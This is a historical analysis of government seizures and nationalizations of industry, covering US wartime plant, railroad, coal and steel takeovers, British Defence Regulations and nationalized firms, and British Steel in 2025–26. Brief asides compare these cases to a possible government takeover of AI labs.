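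Dodge offered to cooperate if the Army took only his shell plant. The day after it arrived, the Army also took the plants that made woodworking machinery and electric motors, which had no part in the dispute. A day later it dismissed Dodge and his vice president. The company's managers seemed to be preparing for a long fight and a lawsuit for damages. The War Department could not turn to the shareholders for help, because Dodge and his vice president held a controlling interest.

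The department chose another company, the Murray Company of Texas, to run the factory. Murray made cotton-processing machinery, and the department checked that the union approved of Murray's labor record. The government took the property through condemnation, a compulsory legal process, and rented the buildings and machines to Murray. In October 1942 Murray accepted the union's contract, including everything the board had ordered, and the troops left.

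Ending the arrangement was harder. The Army could soon buy all its shells elsewhere for less, but the lumber industry needed Woods machinery, and some of the spare parts came only from South Boston. Murray was reluctant to make them without the more profitable shell contracts. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson also thought that letting the machinery plant close would damage the government's labor policy. So until after Germany surrendered, the Army kept ordering shells from a plant it no longer needed. It returned the properties to their owners at the end of August 1945, and a court later awarded the company almost $890,000.

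This is good evidence that the government could keep a factory running for years against its owners' will. But it did so by finding another manufacturer that could make the same products, and it never used this method again during the war.

### Montgomery Ward: a retailer in wartime

Montgomery Ward had more than 600 stores and 78,000 employees (Waxman and Weitzman 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. In 1942 he accepted the War Labor Board's terms for the main Chicago warehouse only after Roosevelt personally ordered him to. A year later he refused to renew the contract, claiming the union no longer represented most of the workers. The union, which had 12,000 members (*April 8, 1952*, ABA Journal), went on strike in April 1944.

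Montgomery Ward's lawyers argued that the 1943 Act did not cover a retailer, because it applied to facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining". Attorney General Francis Biddle disagreed. He pointed out that one of the company's divisions made aircraft parts, that farmers bought about a fifth of their manufactured goods from the company, and that it had described itself as essential to the war when it wanted priority ratings from the War Production Board. The last point was embarrassing for Avery, but it did little to show that a retailer was covered by the Act. Biddle also argued that the president's constitutional powers were enough by themselves in wartime.

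Stimson objected to using soldiers as shop clerks, so Roosevelt gave the job to the Commerce Department. The department still needed soldiers to carry Avery out of his office, and he kept managing most of the company's affairs by telephone. The workers voted to keep their union, and the department left after less than two weeks. In a Gallup poll published on May 6, about 60% of Americans called the seizure a mistake. Waxman and Weitzman think most people saw Avery as a victim of government overreach.

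Avery then refused to sign a new contract with the terms he had disliked in the old one. By December he was also defying the board over ten stores, including four in Detroit where workers had gone on strike. Roosevelt warned that workers in critical war plants might join the strike (The American Presidency Project), and he ordered a second seizure, covering company properties in nine cities. The War Department protested that this was not a job for the Army, but officials decided that no other department could do it after the Commerce Department's failure.

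The Army went much further than the Commerce Department had. It took control of the company's records, dismissed store managers and senior supervisors, and seized additional premises the stores depended on. But it moved slowly on the union's main demands because the seizure was now in court.

The government had brought the case to confirm that it had the authority to act. In 1945 the district court ruled that neither the Act nor the Constitution allowed the seizure, but left the Army in place during the appeal. A divided appeals court reversed the ruling in June, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. By then the workers were bitter about the delay, and disputes over the company's revenues caused more.

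The Army returned the stores at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before the government filed its response in the Supreme Court. In November the Court set aside the appeals ruling and ordered the case dismissed as moot. The government's victory in the appeals court therefore left no precedent, although most of the union's demands were in effect by the time the Army left.

### Nominal possession and real operation

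Most of these seizures were largely nominal. An officer took formal possession, but the old managers kept running the plant. For example, Cleveland Graphite Bronze reopened under a lieutenant colonel after a strike, and the Army left two months later, when it thought the two sides could work together again, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. When the government actually ran a plant, it or a company it hired made the managers' decisions. S. A. Woods is the clearest case, and the second Montgomery Ward seizure came close. The first Montgomery Ward seizure was unintentionally nominal, because Avery kept control from outside the building.

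Taking nominal possession of a plant was often enough to break a deadlock. The strikers at the Salem tanneries belonged to a small union that had split from a larger one, and they had ignored a personal appeal from Roosevelt. Two days after the Army took possession, 82% of the workers reported for work. The threat of prosecution under the 1943 Act probably helped. Workers may also have found it easier to return to a plant under Army control than to give in to their employer or to the rival union.

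Fairchild and Grossman call seizure an "unqualified success" at maintaining production, and say it worked as a way to enforce labor policy for as long as it lasted. They were writing the Army's official history, so some generosity is unsurprising, but the record mostly supports them where managers cooperated. There, the plant still had its designers, engineers and supervisors, and the Army supplied authority and, if necessary, money.

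The government could not supply expertise so easily. In October 1941 the Army seized Air Associates, whose managers had repeatedly defied federal labor boards. The government improved the company's weak finances with advance payments on its contracts, and the War Department pressed the directors into replacing the managers. The new president was willing to negotiate, and on December 26 the company signed a contract with the union. The Army left three days later. Within three months the company was behind on production again, and output recovered only when the old managers regained control in April 1942. The company had been in financial trouble from the start, so the new managers may not deserve all the blame.

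## Running whole industries: railroads and coal mines

When the government seized a single plant, it mostly needed the workers to return or the owner to accept an order. When it takes a whole industry, it can also move equipment, traffic and money between companies that normally compete. The United States tried this with its railroads in the First World War. Its later seizures of railroads and coal mines were also very large, but changed much less about how those industries worked.

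### The congestion of 1917

In April 1917, the month the United States entered the war, the railroads set up a Railroads' War Board and promised to operate as one system. The board pooled box cars, cut passenger trains and persuaded shippers to load cars more heavily. But each railroad kept its usual customers and traffic. Dixon's *Railroads and Government* (1922) attributes this partly to the law. Congress had long treated cooperation between railroads as a threat to competition, and companies that shared the earnings from competitive traffic risked prosecution. A railroad that sent freight over a rival's emptier line therefore lost the income. According to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, the board asked the Attorney General to promise not to prosecute railroads for pooling, and he refused.

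Government departments made the congestion worse by putting priority tags on their shipments. Almost any official could get the tags, and at times more than 80% of rail freight had one. The War Production Board's priority ratings lost their value in the same way 25 years later. Exporters had little reason to wait for a ship before sending goods to port, because foreign buyers usually paid as soon as the goods were on a train. Loaded cars piled up near the Atlantic ports and were used as warehouses, although there was no congestion west of Chicago. Then an exceptionally hard winter blocked the port terminals.

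On November 24 the board told the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities, but by then officials in Washington wanted stronger action. President Wilson proclaimed federal control on December 26 under the Army Appropriations Act of 1916, which let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. Railway Age reports that railroad managers had asked for federal control.

Dixon thinks the railroads might have handled the traffic fairly well if Congress had suspended the antitrust law. They would still have been short of money. They needed new equipment while the government was urging investors to buy war bonds, and regulators were slow to approve higher rates. Two of the main unions had also just asked for raises of about 40%.

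### What unified operation changed

Congress set the terms in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. The government guaranteed each company its average operating income for the three years to June 1917, and had to return the property in about the same condition within 21 months of a peace treaty. Congress also provided a $500 million fund for expenses and equipment. The president could set rates without waiting for the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The Act also suspended the antitrust and anti-pooling laws, according to Financial History (2024).

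William McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury, became Director-General of the railroads and ran them through experienced railroad executives. Unlike the dollar-a-year men of World War II, these executives had to leave their companies and become government employees. McAdoo sometimes passed over a railroad's president for a subordinate who seemed more loyal.

The most valuable change was probably the permit system. A railroad could accept freight only with a permit, which officials issued only if the recipient could unload the car without delay. For exports, they also wanted to be practically certain that a ship would be available. Dixon credits this system alone with allowing the war traffic to move without congestion. Unlike the earlier priority tags, which moved some cars ahead of others in the queue, permits kept cars off the rails until there was somewhere to unload them. Competing railroads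 would have found such a rule hard to enforce, because a shipper turned away by one could try another.

Other changes had mixed results:

- **Routing.** Officials ignored shippers' chosen routes and sent freight the shortest way. In the East this often overloaded the direct lines, so they had to divert traffic back to longer ones.
- **Cars.** Any railroad could use any car. The share of cars on their owners' lines fell from a normal 50% to just over 25% within a year. Eventually many of the coal cars that eastern railroads needed were in the West, and many of the box cars that western grain railroads needed were in the East.
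- **Terminals.** Two rival railroads began using the Pennsylvania Railroad's station in New York. In Chicago, where as many as 19 railroads had served a single plant or district, managers reduced the shunting of cars between lines.
- **Passenger trains.** Officials cut about 10% of passenger train mileage, partly to discourage travel, but travel rose by 8% in 1918 anyway.
- **Equipment.** The government ordered 12 standard types of freight car, where there had reportedly been 2,023 styles. Standard designs sped up manufacturing, but many engineers complained that the standard locomotives did not suit local tracks and grades.

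Under government control, each freight car did little or no more work than before. The average load rose from 27.0 tons in 1917 to 29.1 in 1918, then fell to 27.8 in 1919. The average distance a car moved each day fell from 26.1 miles to 24.9 and then 23.1. Multiplying load by distance suggests that a typical car did about 3% more work in 1918 than in 1917, and about 9% less in 1919. This measure is crude because it ignores the distance cars ran empty, and because business slumped after the armistice. Dixon credits the heavier loads to the campaign that the Railroads' War Board had started before the takeover. In 1918 the government contributed mainly by controlling which freight entered the system and when.

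### Who or what caused the losses

Over the 26 months of federal control, the railroads' operating income fell more than $900 million short of what the government had guaranteed their owners. Critics could point to this as proof of bad management. Walker Hines, who succeeded McAdoo at the start of 1919, blamed the timing of rate increases and the state of the economy.

Wages were the largest new cost. A series of awards added an estimated $965 million a year to operating expenses, and McAdoo extended the basic eight-hour day to all railroad workers. To pay for this, the government made only one general rate increase, in June 1918, which raised freight rates by 25% and passenger fares to at least three cents a mile. But the first large wage award applied from January, so for almost six months the railroads paid the new wages out of the old rates. Hines calculated that if the rate increase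 had also started in January, there would have been no shortfall up to October 1919. He attributed the poor results of 1919 to the slump after the armistice and to the steel and coal strikes.

Hines had an obvious interest in this explanation, but much of the evidence supports him. According to Dixon, wholesale prices rose 76% between 1913 and 1917 while the average freight charge hardly changed, so the government took over railroads whose rates were already far behind costs. Private managers would also have had to raise wages, since they were losing workers to munitions plants. The companies received another large rate increase in August 1920, less than six months after they got their railroads back.

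But Hines could have raised rates in 1919 and chose not to. He argued that an increase would disturb business, give sellers an excuse to raise prices and make the unions harder to deal with. He also expected the private companies to need an increase soon anyway. These reasons were as much political as commercial. A government that runs a railroad will always have such reasons, so rate policy is hard to separate from government management.

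There is less evidence about waste. Dixon considered the official estimates of savings too rough to rely on. McAdoo publicized a $4.6 million cut in executive salaries, but this was less than a tenth of one percent of operating expenses, and most of the displaced executives stayed on their own companies' payrolls. Management probably got worse after the armistice, when many of the best executives went back to private companies and the public wanted its old train services and shipping privileges restored. Officials gave up one shared arrangement after another during 1919.

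### The return to private owners

The railroad unions wanted the government to buy the lines. Hanna writes that under their Plumb Plan, a board of workers, officials and members of the public would have run the railroads, but Congress rejected the plan. The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to their owners on March 1.

The Act eased the change by continuing the wartime income guarantee for a transitional period and generally preventing rate cuts before September 1. After that, the Interstate Commerce Commission had to set rates that would give the railroads as a group an adequate return on the value of their property, but no individual company was guaranteed one. A new Railroad Labor Board took over the wage disputes that had built up during the last year of federal control.

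### Later railroad seizures

Roosevelt took over the railroads at the end of December 1943 to prevent a strike. He made railroad presidents Army colonels, put them in charge of seven regions, and brought in two union representatives as consultants. Hanna reports that wages rose and little else changed before the government gave up control about three weeks later.

President Truman seized hundreds of railroads in 1946 and again in 1948 because of labor disputes. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, he put 195 railroads under the Army to prevent another strike. The Army kept them until 1952, nearly as long as the government had held the railroads after 1917. The companies went on running the trains, though, so the length of a seizure is a poor guide to how much control the government exercised.

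### Why miners struck against the government

In the spring of 1943 the United Mine Workers, led by John L. Lewis, asked the coal companies for higher wages, regular hours and pay for time spent traveling underground. The companies refused, and about 500,000 miners went on strike. On May 1 Roosevelt ordered the Interior Department to take over the mines.

The miners now nominally worked for the government, but had gained nothing they asked for. Less than a month later, the National War Labor Board rejected most of their demands, and the strikes resumed. Time reported that in June, as Congress prepared to pass the War Labor Disputes Act, miners were going back to work for the third time in two months, still without a contract. The first people caught under the Act were 30 minor officers and members of local unions, while Lewis escaped.

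The government had returned many of the mines by late October, but seized some again in November after more strikes. The dispute ended with a provisional agreement on terms, which the board approved in May 1944.

Lewis's union, which had a rule of "no contract, no work", went on strike again in April 1946. In *Text of Argument Made by Attorney General Tom C. Clark*, Clark (1947) told the Supreme Court that only 10% of the miners worked that month. On May 21 Truman ordered a seizure, and Interior Secretary Julius Krug took over about 2,200 soft-coal mines.

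This time the government negotiated as an employer. On May 29 Krug and Lewis signed a contract that gave the miners large raises, a safety code, and funds for retirement, welfare and medical care, and the miners went back to work. The coal companies were not parties to the contract and had strongly opposed many of its terms. Yet they bore most of its cost, because Krug's regulations left the mines' profits and losses with them.

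### *United States v. United Mine Workers*

In October 1946 Lewis asked to reopen the contract. He claimed that it kept a clause from the previous contract that let either side end it after giving notice. The government replied that the contract lasted as long as the government held the mines. It told him to negotiate with the companies or apply to the federal wage board for changes. Lewis refused and announced that the contract would end at midnight on November 20, which amounted to calling a strike.

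On November 18 a federal court ordered the union to withdraw the notice. Lewis ignored the order, and the miners went on strike. The court fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000 for contempt. The union ordered its members back to work on December 7, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*.

The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from issuing orders of this kind in most labor disputes. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law did not apply because the government had seized the mines and was acting as the miners' employer. Private managers remained, but the government could remove them and had negotiated the miners' contract itself. The Court also held that even if the law had applied, Lewis and the union would have had to obey the order until a court overturned it. It upheld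 Lewis's fine but cut the union's to $700,000, plus another $2.8 million if the union did not withdraw the notice.

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, argued that the dispute was still between miners and private companies, and noted that the government had sent the miners back to the owners to bargain. He warned that a future government could seize an industry just to get a court order against a strike, then return it once the strike was broken. Justice Wiley Rutledge added that Congress had considered and rejected allowing such court orders when it wrote the 1943 Act.

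Murphy had a strong point, since the government called itself the employer in court but declined to bargain like one or bear the mines' losses. Still, the government's victory had limits. The 1943 Act banned organizing or funding strikes at seized plants, but it expressly protected individuals who merely stopped working. The government could punish Lewis and his union, but this Act gave it no power to force an individual miner to work.

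### What a takeover added to orders

Running the railroads as one system helped in 1918 because the companies depended on one another. A western farmer could not use a freight car stuck outside New York, and no single railroad could clear the ports. But a coal mine in Illinois could produce coal without help from one in West Virginia, so putting both under one department did little for output beyond ending the strike.

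The income guarantee mattered as much as the power to give orders. A railroad that was paid the same whether it or a rival carried the freight had much less reason to resist sharing. Without compensation, an order to divert traffic would have shifted money from one company to another. Rival AI labs would have a similar reason to resist an order to pool their chips.

But the government could have gotten this cooperation without full control. In 1920 Congress allowed railroads to pool traffic and gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power, in emergencies, to direct cars regardless of who owned them. Martorelli (2024), who calls the 1917–20 experiment "reasonably successful", notes that the government did not repeat it in the Second World War. The 1918 takeover therefore worked partly by getting around laws that Congress could have changed. But new laws alone would not have paid for the equipment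 and higher wages, and the government was unwilling to provide that money without controlling how the railroads spent it.

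## British wartime control and the nationalization of companies

The British government received nearly all of its powers over industry from Parliament in two sittings, while Roosevelt received his from the US Congress in stages over about three years. On August 24, 1939, a week before Germany invaded Poland, the government asked both Houses to pass the Emergency Powers (Defence) Bill that day and planned to obtain royal assent that night, according to Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates. The Act let ministers make Defence Regulations without a separate law for each one, but it ruled out industrial conscription.

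The second Act removed that limit on May 22, 1940, as German troops closed in on the Channel ports. A minister introducing a bill modeled on it in the Australian Senate said it had passed both Houses in less than three hours (Historic Hansard, 1940). Ministers could now require people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at the state's disposal. Clement Attlee, who presented the bill, told the Commons that some firms would in effect work on the government's account, with a 100% tax on excess profits (Hansard, 1940). Compensation would have to be worked out later. James Maxton, a left-wing opponent of the bill, replied that Attlee had been precise about moving workers and vague about taking property (Hansard, 1940).

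### What Parliament could still do

Ministers had to lay each regulation before Parliament, and the Commons could annul it by passing a motion called a Prayer. In Hansard's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*, the Liberal MP Dingle Foot joked that the House's main function was now "to watch and pray". After Foot's motion in October 1939, ministers agreed to rewrite some regulations, including the one on detention without trial.

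MPs could reject a regulation but not amend it, and annulling it did not undo anything ministers had already done under it. They had no such vote on the orders ministers made under a regulation, so they could debate the general power to take over a company but not annul the takeover of a particular one. The courts offered little help. In a case about a similar order, the government's lawyer argued that judges could not interfere even if the minister had misunderstood the facts.

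The Commons sometimes used its power to challenge wartime orders and regulations. In April 1941 the King accepted its request to annul an order on the Sunday opening of theaters (Hansard 1941). MPs also challenged two regulations on the control of companies, in 1941 and 1943, but withdrew both motions after ministers made promises.

### The instruments

| Instrument | What a minister could do | What the owners kept |
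|---|---|---|
| General control (Regulation 55) | Regulate an industry's production, materials and sales by order | The company and its management |
| Requisition | Take land, buildings or equipment | The company, its debts and a claim to compensation |
| Authorized controller | Put in an outsider whose directions the board had to follow | The shares and their seats on the board |
| Government directors (Regulation 54CA, 1943) | Add up to three directors, always a minority | A majority of the board |
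| Replacement of directors (Regulation 78, 1941) | Dismiss directors and appoint others | The shares |
| Share transfer (Regulation 78, 1941) | Take all the shares at a price set by the Treasury | The payment |

General control was the most ordinary of these powers and lasted the longest. Fourteen years after the war, the *Emergency Laws (Repeal) Act 1959* kept a version of Regulation 55 in force.

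Requisition worked well for a field that the Air Ministry wanted as an aerodrome, but badly for a manufacturer in operation. Harold Macmillan, then a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply, explained why in Hansard (1941). The state would get the machines and buildings, while the company would still exist without them, its contracts in doubt and its creditors worse off. Production would also stop while officials sorted this out.

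A controller avoided that problem because the company stayed whole, but he had to work through its directors. William Spens, the Conservative lawyer who moved the 1941 motion, gave an example of an honest disagreement. A company has saved money to repay a loan due in 1945, and the controller wants to spend it on a new factory. The directors object that this would bankrupt the company after the war. They have a legal duty to the company, and Spens doubted that "the national interest" would be a complete defense if shareholders later sued them.

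Macmillan was more worried about directors who obstructed on purpose. He described an unnamed munitions firm whose board had resisted the controller "both in petty and important matters" and then sued the government. The government responded with Regulation 78, which let a minister dismiss such directors or take all the shares, and prevented anyone from applying to wind up the company. Macmillan expected to use it on less than 1% of firms, and to hold it "in terrorem" (as a threat) over a few more. He promised that if the government removed a whole board, it would also buy the shares.

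Taking a company's shares transfers its profits and losses to the state, while replacing its directors changes who makes its decisions. In a company like Anthropic, where a trust generally elects most of the board, the power to replace directors would be more useful to a government than the ordinary shares.

Regulation 54CA, the mildest way of changing a board, caused the largest protest. In April 1943, 128 MPs supported a motion against it. They argued that three unwelcome government directors, outnumbered on the board, could interfere with a company but could not be responsible for it. They withdrew the motion after the government promised that a committee under the industrialist Sir Charles Craven would review each case, and that the Treasury would have to agree that the public money in the firm was substantial (Hansard, 1943). Denis Kendall, an MP who ran an arms factory, said the government's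 directors there were charming, but that their effect on his output had been "precisely nil". He wanted ministers to take over inefficient firms outright.

Under Regulation 58A, the Minister of Labour could also order anyone in the country to do specified work, and could set their pay and conditions, as an MP's question in Hansard (1940) explains. From 1941 another order stopped workers in essential industries from leaving their jobs without permission. The United States never had an equivalent for civilian workers, even at seized plants. A British minister who took over a firm could therefore keep its staff there, whereas an order seizing an American AI lab would not stop its staff from leaving.

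### How much the state owned and ran

Most British war production stayed in private hands. *Government and Industry*, a chapter of Michael Postan's official history of war production, estimates that state-owned factories and dockyards, including factories under private management, employed rather less than a quarter of the war industry's workforce at its peak. The state-run Royal Ordnance Factories, which made guns, explosives and ammunition, employed more than 300,000 people. Postan judges most of them at least as efficient as comparable private firms, though he attributes this as much to their new buildings and specialized equipment as to anything else.

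The government left private companies to run most of the munitions capacity it paid for. Between April 1936 and March 1945 the supply departments spent £1,029 million on buildings and machinery for munitions, of which £767 million went to privately operated factories. The government was also the industry's only customer and its main supplier of materials. The Ministry of Aircraft Production posted officers inside the main aircraft companies and tracked their output daily, but it seldom told them how to organize their factories. Postan thinks the companies would probably have rebuffed it if it had tried. Officials could get most of what they wanted through contracts, money and advice, which helps to explain why they used their strongest powers so rarely.

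### Railways and coal

The government took control of the railways on September 1, 1939, and ran them through a committee of the companies' own general managers, but shareholders kept their shares. From 1941, a revised financial agreement gave the companies a fixed sum of about £43 million a year, and the state kept any surplus. War traffic was so heavy that the state made a large profit, whereas the American railroad guarantee of 1918 had cost taxpayers a lot of money. But some of the British surplus came from putting off maintenance, and the companies ended the war with worn-out track and rolling stock.

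In 1942 coal production was falling, many young miners had left for the army or better-paid factory jobs, and strikes were spreading. Many Labour MPs wanted nationalization, which most Conservatives opposed. The compromise of June 1942 became known as dual control. A new Ministry of Fuel and Power appointed regional controllers, who could direct how the pits were worked. The owners kept the mines, remained financially responsible for them, and still employed the managers.

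Under dual control, a colliery manager took instructions from the state but depended on the owner for his job and his career after the war. Output fell from about 205 million tons in 1942 to about 183 million in 1945. The main causes were an aging workforce and poor equipment rather than dual control. The government started conscripting young men into the mines at the end of 1943, but this did not reverse the decline. The fairest criticism of dual control is that it left nobody with both the authority and the money to modernize the pits.

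The government took over one failing mine completely. In 1943 it bought the shares of the Nottingham and Clifton Colliery for £507, paying sixpence for each £1 share. By the end of 1946, when the pit passed to the National Coal Board, the company owed the ministry £179,751, according to a list of Regulation 78 cases in Hansard (1952).

### Short Brothers

Short Brothers of Rochester built the Sunderland flying boat and the Stirling heavy bomber. It was a pioneer of British aviation, but its methods were suited to building a few fine aircraft a year. Lord Geddes, who had watched the firm during the war, compared its people to the best coachbuilders in the motor trade. He said it had at one time needed about 120,000 hours of labor to build an aircraft when another firm needed 40,000 for a comparable one. Lord Brabazon, a former Minister of Aircraft Production, was more sympathetic. He said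 the industry had grown sixtyfold since 1939, most of the workers were new, and the ministry kept changing its requirements.

The takeover had several stages, which members of the House of Lords described in Hansard's *Short Brothers*:

1. Two investigators, Sir George Schuster and Robert Barlow, reported that the firm could not carry its share of aircraft production as it stood, and that its senior management was a major weakness.
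2. Oswald Short gave up the chairmanship, and the board chose Sir Frederick Heaton to replace him.
3. Heaton proposed changes, and the board overruled him.
4. The minister, Sir Stafford Cripps, put in a controller, who reported that he could not succeed without complete control of the firm.
5. In March 1943 Cripps took all the shares under Regulation 78 and set up a new board, with Heaton still in the chair.

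Cripps told MPs that he needed the shares for "effective control", and that requisition would have given him only the physical assets (Hansard, 1943). Lord Sherwood, for the government, said that no other method would have worked. This is unconvincing, because Regulation 78 also let Cripps dismiss the directors without taking the shares. Geddes and Brabazon gave better reasons for taking them. The government intended to reorganize the firm at great expense, perhaps to build other companies' designs, and the old shareholders should not have to bear the cost. The shareholders might also have sued for the damage to their business. Macmillan's promise of 1941 was another reason to take the shares.

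The critics mostly accepted the change of management. Lord Teviot asked why the government could not pay the shareholders a fixed dividend for the rest of the war, as it had done for the railways. Sherwood replied that the railway agreement covered a whole industry, whereas this was one weak firm in an industry that otherwise stayed private. Other critics feared permanent nationalization. William Astor, a Conservative MP, accused Cripps of using a temporary difficulty to make a lasting change "by the back door". Cripps answered that the regulation contained no provision for returning the shares, and that a later government could decide what to do with them.

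The price was 29s. 3d. for each ordinary share and 22s. 3d. for each preference share, for a total of £1,472,182. The Chancellor said in Hansard (1943) that these were the middle market prices on March 17, shortly before the transfer. The shareholders could appeal to an independent accountant, and the government had to pay any higher figure he set. They also argued that the government should value the whole business and divide the result among the shares, because it had bought the entire company and stock market prices are what investors pay for small holdings. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Short v Treasury Commissioners* because shareholders "are not, in the eye of the law, part owners of the undertaking". The House of Lords agreed in 1948, so the government did not have to pay extra for control of the company.

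In the year to March 1944, the group delivered 69% more aircraft than in the year before, with fewer workers on average, Cripps reported (Hansard, 1944). He was answering a question from Schuster, whose inquiry had started the process, so neither man was neutral. Output had also been poor the year before, and it might have recovered partly because new workers gained experience. Still, a 69% increase with a smaller workforce is hard to explain without better management. It is weaker evidence for public ownership, since the chairman stayed the same and the main change was that his board no longer overruled him. When an MP asked Cripps a week later to take over the rest of the aircraft industry, he answered "No, Sir" (Hansard, 1944).

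The shareholders never got their company back. The government still held it in 1952, and sold the aircraft business to the Canadian company Bombardier in 1989.

### Power Jets

In *‘The Thin Edge of the Wedge?’*, Millward and Singleton (2010) draw partly on the historian David Edgerton's work to count three companies that Britain nationalized during the war. The other two were S. G. Brown, which made precision instruments, and Power Jets. Including the colliery would bring the total to four.

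Power Jets was closer to a research laboratory than a factory. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, set it up in 1936 with a few private backers to develop his jet engine. By the war, it depended on the state for nearly everything. The government was its only real customer and had largely supplied the facilities of the firms working on jet engines, as Cripps noted in Hansard (1944). The government had also shared the firm's work with larger manufacturers that could produce engines in quantity, including Rolls-Royce.

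Whittle had suggested nationalizing the whole jet-engine industry. Cripps decided to nationalize only Power Jets, and said he wanted a permanent government center for gas-turbine research. In December 1943 he told the company's directors that the Treasury would pay no more than £100,000. They reluctantly accepted about £135,000 in January 1944, after the ministry had refused arbitration, according to *Power Jets a brief resumé*. Grace's Guide gives the exact sum as £135,563 10s.

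Many of the smaller shareholders thought this unfair. They had risked their own money on an unproven engine, while its other manufacturers worked under government contracts and received Power Jets' knowledge. Cripps replied in Hansard (1944) that the directors had negotiated the terms and the shareholders could vote on them. The vote gave them little power, because without its only customer and the use of state-owned facilities, the company would have had almost nothing to sell. Public money had paid for much of what made the firm valuable, so a low price was not necessarily unfair. But because the sale was formally voluntary, Power Jets' shareholders had no right to the independent valuation that Short Brothers' shareholders had when the government took their company by compulsion.

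The new state company soon lost the people who had made it worth buying. Private engine makers did not want a government competitor, and the ministry decided to confine the company to research. Whittle, who wanted to keep designing and building engines, resigned from the board in January 1946, and sixteen of the engineers left after him. The government merged what remained with the turbine division of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, according to the Science Museum Group's *Power Jets (Research and Development) Limited*. The engineers left because of the limits on their work, not simply because the state owned the company. A government that took over an AI lab and narrowed its research could lose staff for the same reason.

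### Whether the Crown could avoid paying

Regulation 78 and the wartime compensation law set out how the state would pay. The government also had an older power, the royal prerogative, which lets ministers act in the Crown's name without Parliament's permission. If ministers could have used it to take property in wartime, they might have been able to ignore the terms of any statute.

In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Crown could not use the royal prerogative to avoid a statutory duty to pay for property it took. In 1916 the War Office had taken over a London hotel to house staff of the Royal Flying Corps. It offered a discretionary payment, but the owners wanted full compensation as a right. An Act of 1842 allowed the Crown to take land for defense and required it to pay. The government argued that the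 prerogative let it take the hotel without meeting that requirement. The judges held that once Parliament has regulated a power by statute, the Crown must use the statute and accept its conditions, since the statute would otherwise be pointless. The closest American counterpart is the steel seizure case of 1952.

In 1942 British forces in Burma destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations to keep them from the advancing Japanese. No statute covered the destruction. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords held by three to two that the royal prerogative made it lawful, but that the Crown still had to compensate the owner, except for damage done in the course of battle.

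The company did not benefit from its victory, because Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965. The Act abolished the right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damaged or destroyed in war, including in past cases. The two judgments therefore protect owners against ministers but not against Parliament. In the United States, owners can appeal to the Fifth Amendment, which Congress cannot repeal by an ordinary law.

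### British Steel, 2025–26

Parliament showed in April 2025 that it could still act in a day in peacetime. Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, was considering closing the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country that made steel from raw materials. A blast furnace that cools uncontrollably may never work again, and the stocks of coking coal and iron ore were running down. The government recalled Parliament on Saturday, April 12, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 became law that evening.

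The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025, which Parliament passed in a day, let the Business Secretary order a steel company to keep using particular equipment if it had stopped or might stop. Disobeying was a crime, and officials could then enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves. The government bought the raw materials that kept British Steel's furnaces burning. The company's owner, Jingye, kept its shares, so the arrangement was more like appointing a wartime controller than nationalization. The Act had no expiry date. Parliament could pass a similar law for an AI company just as quickly, but it would be much less useful if the company's chips were abroad.

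The government controlled British Steel for fifteen months without owning it, then nationalized it on July 16, 2026. Nationalization secured 2,700 jobs at Scunthorpe, according to Ingham (2026) in *British Steel nationalised as ministers refuse to let it go bust*. An independent valuer will decide whether Jingye gets any compensation, according to *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026).

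Jingye says the government was willing to pay "almost zero" for British Steel. That might be a fair price for the shares, since in 2025 the company put its own losses at around £700,000 a day, and the owners of the Nottingham colliery got sixpence a share for a similar reason. Jingye answers that it invested heavily and returned the business to profit within a year of buying it in 2020, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It has also opened talks under an investment treaty and reserved the right to go to international arbitration. This gives it an option that Burmah Oil did not have, because Parliament cannot change a treaty by itself. British Steel is now publicly owned, but the compensation has not been settled. On August 25 Jingye again demanded payment for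 all its losses, according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026).

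## The steel seizure that failed in 1952

British ministers took over companies under powers that Parliament had given them. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike, although Congress had passed no law authorizing him to do so. The companies sued, and less than eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The case remains the leading American decision on whether a president can seize a company without permission from Congress.

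### A wage dispute under price controls

By late 1951 the war had pushed steel production to a record, but steelworkers had not had a raise since 1950. In November their union asked for 35 cents more an hour, according to Korman's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a primer on the case that relies heavily on Marcus's *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (1994). Separate federal agencies controlled wages and prices at the time, so a company that agreed to a raise could not be sure that officials would let it charge more for its steel.

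On December 22, nine days before the union's contracts expired, Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend terms but not impose them. The union put off its strike. On March 20 the board recommended raises and benefits worth about 26 cents an hour. The union would accept this, but the companies refused unless they could charge $12 more per ton. Truman thought other industries would then demand increases too, and the price controls would collapse.

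In private the two sides were much closer. On April 3 officials offered the companies $4.50 a ton, and the companies asked for at least $5.50. The talks failed anyway. On April 4 the union gave notice of a nationwide strike, to start just after midnight on the morning of April 9.

### Executive Order 10340

At 10:30 p.m. on April 8, Truman announced on television and radio that he had ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills. Sawyer took over 88 of them at midnight, by Korman's count. Like Roosevelt's order for S. A. Woods ten years earlier, Executive Order 10340 cited the Constitution and laws in general but did not name a statute.

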